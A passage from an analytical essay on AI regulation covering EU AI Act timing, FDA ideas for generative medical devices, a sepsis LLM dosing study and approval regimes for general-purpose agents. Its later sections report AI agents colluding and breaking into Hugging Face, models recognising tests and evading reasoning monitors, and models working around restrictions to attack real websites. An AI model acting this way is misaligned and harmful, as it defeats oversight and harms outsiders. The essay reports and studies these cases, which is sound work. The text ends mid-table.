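Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including the benefits policy, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, including the sepsis policy. The Official Journal of the European Union attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

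Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model are exempt too if the design is unchanged. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that might bring the system under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. A city that started using the benefits policy in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the Act's high-risk requirements applied, although data-protection law and ordinary rights of appeal would still protect its residents. The delay matters less for the sepsis policy, because the MDR already requires a notified body and a clinical evaluation.

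A *harmonised standard* is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, companies that follow it are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law, according to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman. Under the AI Act, this presumption of compliance covers only the requirements that the standard addresses.

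By October 2026 one harmonised standard, EN 18286, was in effect. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that it was adopted on 12 July and took effect on 14 October. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that it covers quality management, which Article 17 requires. CEN and CENELEC, which wrote the standard, describe it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) as part of a broader set and not specific to any sector. Other standards were still in preparation, and the one on cybersecurity was a draft in July, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026).

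A quality management standard can require the sepsis company to keep records of its tests and assign responsibility for them, but it can't specify how large an effective sample size should be or when a policy needs a trial. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC argues that the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify. This is an advantage because an auditor can check whether a company fixed its threshold before seeing the results. But the company in the earlier benefits example could follow such a process perfectly and still launch the policy that wrongly refuses 400 families.

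The delay is easier to justify for some duties than for others. Without agreed standards, companies might spend heavily on tests that authorities later reject, and two national authorities might judge the same system differently. But a provider doesn't need a European standard to write down a threshold before testing, keep logs or check a sample of refusals. The EU could have applied those duties on the original date and postponed only the parts that depend on technical detail.

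### The proposal to move medical devices

The difference between the two sections of Annex I could matter a great deal for the sepsis policy. For products in Section A, which includes medical devices, Articles 9 to 15 apply directly alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few provisions apply directly, and the EU has to write AI requirements into each product law separately.

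In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out to revise the device rules and change the Annex I list. It would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Medical Device Network reports that the European Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move medical devices to Section B. But in the negotiations over the July amendments, the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both sets of requirements. Its position prevailed, according to MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. Machinery moved to Section B, while medical devices stayed in Section A. The December proposal is still pending, and the Council of the EU reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

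The industry argues that the current arrangement makes companies do the same work twice. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety under the MDR, and the paper says that a separate procedure for the AI would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check". This overstates the separation, since Article 43(3) puts both sets of requirements into one assessment and companies can combine their documentation. The July amendments also offer a narrower remedy, requiring the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws already give equal or better protection, so that it can limit the duplicated AI Act duties.

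The association is right about the most important evidence for the sepsis policy, because the requirement to show a benefit to patients comes from the MDR and would still apply after the move. The AI Act adds more specific requirements for automatic logs, thresholds fixed before testing, protection against doctors relying too much on the software, and control of feedback loops when the policy learns from its own effects.

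Whether those requirements would survive depends on how the EU rewrote the device rules. For machinery, the July amendments oblige the Commission to carry over the relevant AI Act requirements in new rules that apply by 2 August 2028. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* describes a looser duty in the device proposal, under which the Commission would update the MDR's general requirements "taking into account" the AI Act. Parliament and the Council could remove most of the risk by giving medical devices the same guarantee as machinery, with a deadline before the AI Act's requirements stop applying directly to them.

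## FDA ideas for generative and agentic medical devices

Device reviewers usually test software on a representative sample of its possible inputs and outputs. This works for the sepsis policy, which chooses among 25 pairs of doses, but less well for generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. A doctor could type almost anything into a sepsis chatbot, and the chatbot might answer the same question differently each time.

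On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It asks the public 26 questions and sets no policy. The agency has not said whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many companies had expected draft guidance, and that formal policy could be months or years away.

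It is unclear whether the FDA has authorised a generative device. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it has not. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025 that uses a language model to talk with patients, with an underlying fixed protocol. The spokesperson and Innolitics may be using different definitions of a generative device.

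### Independence and consequences

The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each software function by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on both. Advice on adjusting background insulin also only provides information, but it carries more risk. The table applies the four levels of independence to sepsis.

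| Level of activity | What the sepsis software would do | Who could stop a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive information | Show the predicted chance of survival | The doctor, who still has to choose a dose |
| Action-directing information | Recommend a dose | The doctor, by questioning the advice |
| Action under supervision | Change the infusion while a clinician watches | The clinician, by intervening in time |
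| Autonomous action | Run the pump alone | Possibly nobody |

The last three versions belong at the severe end of the second axis, because a wrong dose can kill a patient in shock. The first might rank a little lower, since a survival estimate is only one of many things a doctor considers.

The FDA would look at how a product works in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make its advice less directive. It would also consider how a conversation might develop, since a nurse might begin by asking what a lactate reading means and end by asking how much vasopressor to give. Acceptance rates from early trials could help show how much a product directs treatment. In the Chinese insulin trial, doctors accepted almost every recommendation, so the software influenced treatment more than the word "recommendation" suggests.

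In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. Covington identifies a larger gap: the FDA doesn't say what evidence each part of the grid would require. Two reviewers could therefore agree on where the sepsis policy belongs but disagree about whether it needs a randomised trial.

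The grid also covers only medical devices. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots even if their makers don't market them for health.

### Examining software as if it were a doctor

Medical schools and licensing bodies test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and skills, supervise new doctors and reassess them later. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard proposed overseeing generative AI in a similar way. The FDA is considering a version of this, which it calls a *competency-based approach*.

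In the first stage, *benchmarking*, evaluators run the software on many test cases without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups.

| Group | What evaluators would test | Possible test for sepsis software |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty | Does it ask for help when readings conflict? |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Does it notice a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms? |
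| Generalisability | Consistency across repeated runs, wordings and groups of patients | Does the dose stay the same if the readings appear in another order? |
| Agentic conduct | Planning, noticing failed tools, stopping for human approval | Does it stop if the pump doesn't confirm a change? |

The FDA would test the finished device, not the *foundation model* it is built on, which is a general model that many products can use. This makes sense because different instructions can make the same model recommend different doses. Evaluators would set the pass mark before testing. Any grader, whether a person or another language model, would have to be independent of both the device company and the foundation model's developer. Public question sets are risky because the model's training data may include the answers.

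The second stage, *clinical confirmation*, could use any of five methods: tests on real patients' past data, silent runs on live cases, consultations with actors, clinicians' review of real cases, or a prospective study. The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study.

A sepsis dosing policy should need a clinical trial. Tests on past data and silent running show only the results of the doses doctors chose. Clinicians who review a case can say only whether a dose seems reasonable, and actors playing patients can't show how a dose affects someone with sepsis.

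According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA suggests comparing many devices with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. This suits software meant to match good current practice, but a sepsis policy meant to improve on that practice would score lower whenever it disagreed with the panel, even when the policy was right.

### What an examination can predict

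An examination is useful only if its results also help predict skills it didn't test. Suppose r is the correlation between the examination score and an untested skill across everyone who takes the examination. In the simplest model, someone who scores two standard deviations above average is expected to be 2r standard deviations above average at the untested skill. That is 1.6 standard deviations if r is 0.8, but only 0.4 if r is 0.2.

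Among doctors, r is probably fairly high, because they learn in similar ways and a doctor who can explain how to treat shock has usually seen patients in shock. A language model can learn to answer written questions without that experience, so it might pass the examination and still fail to notice that a blood-pressure sensor has come loose. Regulators would have to measure r for models, and a value found for one generation might not hold for the next.

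Models are easier to test than doctors in some ways. An evaluator can give a model 10,000 cases and repeat each one 20 times, which would be impractical with a doctor. But a model's mistakes can also affect more patients. A doctor who misunderstands a dosing rule puts their own patients at risk, whereas a faulty model could make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

A medical licence shows that a doctor can use existing medicine competently. It doesn't certify new treatments, which researchers test separately, usually in trials. Software that applies sepsis guidelines resembles a newly qualified doctor in this respect. A policy that has learned a new way of dosing is closer to a new drug and would still need a trial after passing the examination.

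The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" for a related reason. It says the word implies a general, human-like ability, and it prefers tests of each task a device is meant to perform.

### Foundation models that somebody else controls

A company that builds sepsis software on another firm's language model may know little about how that model works. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the model can affect important device behavior, including which requests the device refuses.

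The FDA therefore suggests voluntary *master files*. The model's developer would send confidential information directly to the agency, and device companies could refer to it with the developer's permission. A file might include the sources of the training data, known failures in healthcare and a commitment to give notice of updates. It would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

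Information about training data would be particularly useful for the sepsis policy. If the model had learned from the same records that the company used for testing, the test would not be independent. But a voluntary scheme may not produce this information. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and the incentive is weakest for those with the most embarrassing failures.

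Updates are a more immediate problem, because the model's developer could change it without the device company knowing. The company could sign a contract that keeps the version fixed, and could run the software every night on 1,000 stored patient records. If the recommended doses changed, the company could switch the software off until somebody found out why. The nightly test would detect a change but wouldn't show whether the new doses were better or worse.

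### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it could "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if the company monitored it more closely after sale. The company might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for gradual changes in performance.

Innolitics, which sells engineering and regulatory services to device makers, strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a study before launch tests one version at one moment, and that paying for it before earning any revenue can bankrupt a company. Monitoring can also find failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says that FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to rely on this.

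The exchange is reasonable if monitoring can detect the harm soon enough, which depends on the kind of harm. A clinician who reviews a sample of outputs can recognise a dose in the wrong units. A rise in deaths is much harder to detect. Suppose the sepsis policy raises mortality from 30% to 32%, and the company compares deaths with the old rate. It would need about 4,200 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and by then the policy would have caused about 80 extra deaths. This calculation also assumes that mortality would otherwise have stayed at 30%. If hospitals had started admitting sicker patients, the rise might not be due to the policy.

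None of the three kinds of monitoring would solve this, because none includes a comparison group. A staged rollout in random order would provide one, but it would be a trial and should have a trial's protections for patients.

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is over who should be responsible for these devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their products. That is fair for sepsis dosing, since a doctor treating a patient in shock has no time to investigate the software. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but don't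 always. She welcomes the attention to monitoring and thinks hospitals should also vet the tools they use.

Monitoring also depends on hospitals being able to report problems in a useful form. In a more general letter about AI devices, the American Hospital Association (AHA) asked the FDA to update its adverse event reporting system so that reports could cover bias, invented information and changes in a model's performance.

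### Software that acts in several steps

An *agentic* system plans a series of steps and carries them out with other software. A sepsis agent might read the patient's record, order a lactate test, choose a dose, adjust the pump and message the nurse. The FDA asks whether such systems need extra evaluation but does not propose separate rules for them.

There are at least two reasons to think they do. First, small error rates add up over a sequence of steps. If each of ten steps goes right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about one sequence in ten contains a mistake. Second, past records contain less evidence about each combination of actions than about each action alone. Adding two yes-or-no choices, whether to order a test and whether to call a doctor, turns 25 possible actions into 100.

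One of the FDA's proposed benchmarks would check that an agent stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible. A sepsis agent would have to stop before almost every dose, which would make it little more independent than software that recommends doses.

### Keeping a language model's choices within the records

A developer can also make a language model easier to evaluate by limiting its possible answers. The November 2026 study *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* does this with a system called R-LLMC. The language model reads a patient's measurements and learns to imitate doctors, but can answer only with one of the 25 dose pairs. The researchers can therefore calculate the exact probability of each pair, which off-policy evaluation requires and free text doesn't provide.

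R-LLMC draws eight proposals from the language model. A second model, the critic, has learned from patients' outcomes and makes two estimates of each dose's value. R-LLMC sets aside doses on which the two estimates differ widely, unless that would leave none, and picks the best of the rest. The chance that it recommends dose a is

P(a) = F(a)⁸ − F⁻(a)⁸

where F(a) is the total probability that the language model gives to a and every lower-ranked dose, and F⁻(a) is the same total without a. An invented example with three doses shows the effect.

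| Critic's ranking | Chance of each proposal being this dose | Chance that R-LLMC recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 10% | 57% |
| Second | 30% | 41% |
| Worst | 60% | 2% |

R-LLMC can't choose a dose that the language model would never propose, but it can turn an uncommon dose into the usual recommendation. Even if the language model imitated doctors perfectly, each decision could multiply a record's importance weight by nearly eight, so after five decisions the weight could be almost 33,000.

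The researchers tested the system on 500 patients from MIMIC-III. The scale runs from −1 for death to +1 for survival, with a small discount for later outcomes.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | FQE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Language model without sepsis training | 0.181 | 0.308 |
| Language model trained to imitate doctors | −0.108 | 0.583 |
| R-LLMC without the check on disagreement | 1.022 | 0.678 |
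| R-LLMC | 0.881 | 0.685 |

The reported gain of 0.214 is the difference between R-LLMC and the doctors in the first column of estimates, but other figures in that column are not believable. The model that imitates doctors has a negative value, which would mean most of its patients die, and one version of R-LLMC scores above the maximum of 1. R-LLMC's own score converts to a mortality of roughly 2%, but 15.2% of these patients died.

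This is because the effective sample size was 1.9 patients out of 500, with a single patient carrying two-thirds of the total weight. The researchers had also capped 47% of the ratios that make up the weights. FQE doesn't use those weights, but its estimate of the doctors' value was 0.10 below the doubly robust figure. That gap is nearly as large as the 0.118 gain FQE found for R-LLMC.

The estimated gain didn't come from the language model either. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary numerical model that also imitated doctors, the FQE estimate was 0.711, slightly higher than R-LLMC's. The language model's advantage is that doctors can read its inputs and outputs. A separate model writes an explanation after R-LLMC has chosen the dose, so the explanation can't influence the choice, but it also doesn't show why R-LLMC chose that dose. The study did not test how doctors would respond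 to these explanations.

The researchers were more cautious with 571 patients from a hospital in Beijing. They mixed R-LLMC with the local doctors' usual choices until the effective sample size in a validation group was at least ten and no patient carried more than a tenth of the weight. The estimated gain over the doctors was 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.043 to 0.172. This estimate rests on more than one or two patients, but it is compatible with no benefit. The mixing may not be the only reason the gain was smaller, because this analysis covered only vasopressors and a different group of patients.

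## Whether these rules could serve general-purpose AI

Trials, change plans and conformity assessments all begin with a product that has a stated job, but general-purpose AI has no single job. Suppose a company wants to release an agent, a language model that can browse the web, write and run code, send email and use any account its owner connects. One customer might use it to book flights, another to analyse laboratory results and a third to maintain a firm's servers. A regulator has to decide what evidence to ask the company for.

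The rules for medicine and product safety rest on at least six assumptions. Most of them hold for the sepsis policy but not for the agent.

| What the rules presuppose | Sepsis policy | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| A stated intended use | Dosing patients in septic shock | Whatever the user asks for |
| A bounded set of actions | 25 pairs of doses | Anything that code, a browser or an email can do |
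| A measurable outcome | Survival for 90 days | Different for every task, and often a matter of opinion |
| Independent cases | One patient's death rarely causes another's | Many copies share the same faults and may contact one another |
| Containable harm | Patients in the participating hospitals | Anybody the agent can reach online |
| Tests that resemble use | A patient's body responds to fluid in the same way during a trial | The model may act differently if it recognises a test |

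It is easy to overlook that test cases may not be independent. Suppose a developer rewords 100 scenarios 300 times each and runs the resulting 30,000 test tasks without a harmful action. If the tasks were independent, the rule of three would put the harm rate below 1 in 10,000. But if results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for patients who share a hospital, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, gives a factor of about 31. The 30,000 tasks then provide roughly as much information as 970 independent ones, and the harm rate could be as high as 1 in 320.

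Agents can also affect one another directly. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Because the agents had communicated, counting them as 1,200 separate tests would have been a serious error.

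### Trials of one use at a time

A trial still works well when it tests a single use. An airline could randomly assign refund claims to staff with or without the agent's help, much as the city could test its benefits policy. The airline would have results within weeks.

The result would apply only to refunds handled by one version of the agent with one set of permissions. The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the social effects of AI, argues that the FDA's approach transfers most directly to an application or eventual use, and faces "potentially intractable challenges" when applied to a foundation model. The natural solution is to certify each use separately. The FDA's idea of grading medical software by how independently it operates and how serious the consequences of its errors are could help decide which uses need a trial.

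Users keep inventing new uses for general-purpose AI, so a company that blocked every uncertified use would be selling a set of narrow products. Requiring certification is sensible for prescribing drugs but not for planning a holiday, so a regulator would need to list the high-stakes uses that need certification and leave the rest alone.

Some dangers also exist before anyone chooses a use for a model. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out that a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk of being stolen, whereas outsiders might steal a model or build a similar one. A model that can attack computer networks still has that ability when it is used to process refunds. A trial of how it handles refunds wouldn't test for that ability, and no trial could ethically wait for a catastrophe to happen in order to measure the risk.

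To avoid waiting for deaths, drug regulators often use a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement (such as tumour growth in cancer) that stands in for the outcome people care about. For the agent, a surrogate might be how often it exceeds its permissions in tests. Researchers can compare tumour growth with later survival in thousands of patients, but nobody has comparable data connecting an agent's conduct in tests with large-scale disasters.

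Limiting the agent's permissions is a more practical fix, since it bounds the damage without requiring anyone to predict every task. An agent that can draft an email but not send it can't do much harm unless a person sends the email. A $50 spending limit keeps the loss from a bad purchase tolerable for one customer, but a fault shared by a million customers' agents could still cost $50 million in an afternoon. Permission to run code is the hardest to limit, because code can do nearly anything its computer can. A developer who grants it also has to restrict the computer, for example by cutting off its network connection.

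The business that certifies a use may know little about the underlying model. Master files like those the FDA has suggested could narrow that gap. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the certifying business also often has less expertise and money than the model's developer.

### Conformity assessment without an intended purpose

The record-keeping parts of conformity assessment suit a general-purpose agent well. An auditor can check that a company logs every action, controls its software versions and fixes its test thresholds in advance, whatever the agent is doing. Choosing the thresholds is harder because they depend on the task. Completing 98% of tasks correctly might be excellent for planning holidays but terrible for paying salaries. EU law also uses a system's purpose to decide whether it is high-risk.

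The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from their uses. Under Article 25, a business that adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as deciding benefit claims, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must complete the conformity assessment. This amounts to certifying each high-risk use the Act lists.

The developer of the model itself has different duties, which began to apply in August 2025. It must keep technical documentation and tell businesses that build on the model what the model can and can't do. If the model has *systemic risk*, Article 55 also requires the developer to test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

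No notified body examines the model, and its developer needs no permission to release it. After release, the European Commission can demand documents, test the model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Relying on supervision after release avoids the problem of intended use, but withdrawal comes too late if anyone can already download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The computing threshold is also a crude measure of danger, since better methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing.

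OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. This was an early test of the duty to report incidents, and the article questions how far the Act requires such reports. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that breaks into a company's servers but does little damage might therefore not qualify, even though a regulator would want to know about it.

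### A change plan for a model update

Suppose a regulator has authorised version 1 of the agent for office work. It may read files, draft email and run code on an isolated computer. The company now wants to release version 2, which has had more training. The table uses the parts of an FDA change control plan.

| Part of the plan | What the company would write | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
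| Description of changes | More training, with the same tools, permissions and users | Partly: the permissions can stay fixed, but training may add abilities that nobody listed |
| Data management | Test tasks kept out of training; logs showing which version took each action | Well |
| Retraining | What triggers an update, and which safeguards must stay in place | Well |
| Performance evaluation | A limit for each known kind of failure, fixed before testing | Well for known failures, badly for new ones |
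| Update procedures | Release to 1% of customers first, with version 1 ready to return | Well, except for harm that nobody can undo |
| Impact assessment | The effect of each change alone and of all of them together | Badly, because one round of training changes many abilities at once |

The agent is in one respect easier to test than the sepsis policy, because an evaluator can give both versions the same 10,000 office tasks with identical starting files and watch what each does. For tasks with a checkable result, such as repairing a program, this removes the main problem of off-policy evaluation.

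The plan would also need measures of misconduct. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes one, an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. A change plan could set a limit on this rate, but no failures in 100 runs, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%. OpenAI built the evaluation in response to the Hugging Face incident, so it tests for a failure that had already happened.

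The plan therefore needs a rule for unexpected capabilities. If version 2 can do something dangerous that version 1 couldn't, such as breaking into well-defended networks, it should fall outside the plan and need a new review, even if it meets every limit. As with the sepsis policy, every new version should be compared with the one the regulator authorised.

Such a rule would exclude most major releases, which are meant to add new abilities. A change plan would suit bug fixes, minor retraining and support for more languages.

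### Models that recognise a test

A liver responds to a drug the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but the wording and surroundings of a task can reveal to a language model that the task is artificial. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the technical report published with the model, reported more signs of this than in its predecessor. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

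Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and never takes the shortcut in those. Evaluators will then observe a failure rate of 0.2 × 5% = 1%. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 5%, just as adding patient records doesn't remove confounding. If the next version behaves the same in real use but recognises 99% of tests, the observed rate will fall to 0.05%, making it look 20 times as safe.

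A model may recognise a test without behaving better because of it. Evaluators can investigate this by giving the model the same task with and without the signs that it is a test. They can also replay tasks from real use, or study the model's internal workings for evidence that it is treating a task as a test. The most direct check is to compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in monitored real use. In the example, that comparison would reveal the fivefold gap if the monitors caught the shortcuts.

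An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A regulator could still use test results to reject a model, because a failure in a test is a real failure even if the model has recognised the test. Using them to approve a model also requires assuming that it behaves the same way outside the tests.

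### Tests that reach outsiders

A more realistic test is harder for a model to recognise, but it can also affect real people and computers. In one set of cybersecurity evaluations, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models had none of the cyber safeguards in released products because the evaluators wanted to measure their full abilities. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

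When Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of harm. Mistaking reality for a simulation therefore doesn't fully explain this behaviour. Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Other unintended actions occurred outside tests of hacking. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident.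 Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Clinical trial rules offer little protection here, because consent and monitoring are designed for people who enrol, and the website's owner and the Philadelphia police had not enrolled. The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap. It exempts testing and development before a product's release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, and it isn't clear whether a test that reaches the internet by accident counts as real-world.

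Developers can contain tests better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But a test without the internet is less like real use, and the model may recognise it more easily. Because a test can't be both completely contained and completely realistic, developers need to move in stages, from an isolated copy of the web to a few approved sites and then to a small group of customers.

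The strongest reason to borrow from trial rules is that the risk begins before anyone sells the product. A version of the FDA's investigational exemption could require a developer to state which tools the model will have during a test, what it could reach if its isolation failed, who will monitor the test and when they must stop it. It could also require the developer to promptly notify any outsiders affected. A lighter version might apply to routine tests on isolated computers, as one does to medical studies that pose no significant risk.

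US lawmakers have begun to define which events developers should report. The July 2026 text of the proposed FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. It also counts a model deceiving its developer if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. That exception is sensible, because developers should be free to look for deception. But a test that harms an outsider should count as an incident whatever the evaluators intended.

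### An FDA for AI and its critics

Proposals for an AI regulator modelled on the FDA predate ChatGPT. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Tutt argued that criminal and tort law would fail to control the most dangerous algorithms, and that a federal agency should approve certain kinds before anyone could sell or distribute them. Requiring approval means that the maker must show a product is safe, the AI Now Institute explains, rather than the public or an enforcement agency having to show that it caused harm. However, Tutt's agency would judge each algorithm for its intended use, and it is unclear how it would treat a general-purpose agent with no specific intended use.

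In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, applied the idea to foundation models, starting from the FDA's rules for high-risk medical devices. It examined the agency's power to approve a test's protocol as well as judge the results, which could stop an AI developer from choosing an easy test. *Safe before sale* also argues that an assessment must consider the setting, the users' competence and whether people can choose not to deal with the system, because examining the model alone can't reveal these things.

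Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse. Companies test carefully because the regulator can refuse, and the regulator needs the test results to refuse sensibly. In medicine, the regulator can also identify the product, see who is developing it and measure its risks. Liver damage from drugs, for example, has known signs, and there are decades of statistics on it.

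Frontier AI lacks much of this. Customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, so it is unclear when the model becomes a new product. Tests tend to cover dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare them to the financial stress tests before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They think the most important obstacles may be the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk and the difficulty of enforcing the rules.

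Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation. The FDA's powers grew slowly, from inspecting and removing products under a 1906 law to reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Regulators could likewise begin with reporting duties and learn from them, though Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms might happen before regulators have learned enough. *Certified Safe* (2024) supports approval regulation for frontier AI but sets out steps that governments need to take first, so the two sides disagree more about the goal than about whether governments are ready now.

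Critics also object to the delay. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a six-month review of the first model would have ended months after its replacement appeared. Carpenter and Ezell reply in general terms that the main cost of approval comes from the experiments, not the regulator's decision. Many experiments on an agent take only hours, which weakens the objection, but building a test that predicts real behaviour takes much longer.

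A deadline for the regulator would limit the delay but could make the review a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a plan that would require testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, but wouldn't let the centre block a release and would let the developer go ahead if the tests ran late. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether the centre had enough staff to finish on time. Follow-up also depends on funding. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 31% of the follow-up studies they had promised.

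Another objection is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Large developers can afford compliance departments that a start-up can't, and they have most of the expertise a regulator would need. Having few companies makes supervision easier, as Carpenter and Ezell suggest, but also gives each company more influence over the supervisor. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Government assessors would at least not depend on developers for their fees.

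### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long used them. For AI, the developer would make a claim about the harm to avoid, break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. A safety case is more flexible than a trial or a product standard because it doesn't require a list of uses or a single test score.

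The main claim about the office agent might be that it won't damage outside computer networks. The company could argue that the agent lacks the skill, that isolation and monitoring would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. The first argument is weaker if the model is capable, and the last is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested, so much of the case would then depend on isolation and monitoring.

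A reviewer should check whether isolation and monitoring could fail together. Suppose isolation fails in one run in 1,000 and monitoring misses one escape in 100. If the failures are independent, an undetected escape happens once in 100,000 runs. But an agent skilled enough to defeat the isolation may also be good at evading the monitor. In the worst case, the monitor misses every escape, and an undetected escape happens once in 1,000 runs.

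Anthropic (2025) published an early example of such an argument in a pilot report. The company argued that its models from summer 2025 posed no significant risk of *sabotage*, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report did not cover harms from people deliberately misusing a model. A narrow claim is easier to examine, but a reader could easily mistake it for a claim that the models were safe in general.

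The developer also chooses the evidence, and a good writer can make a weak case persuasive. Under the medical rules, a device sponsor must include adverse and unpublished results in its application. An AI safety case should likewise list the tests the model failed, the tests the developer abandoned and any changes made after a failure. An independent reviewer needs the right to run new tests, and somebody needs the power to refuse approval.

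### Outside auditors and power to block a release

These proposals and duties differ most in who judges the evidence and what happens if it is poor.

| Arrangement | Who judges | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
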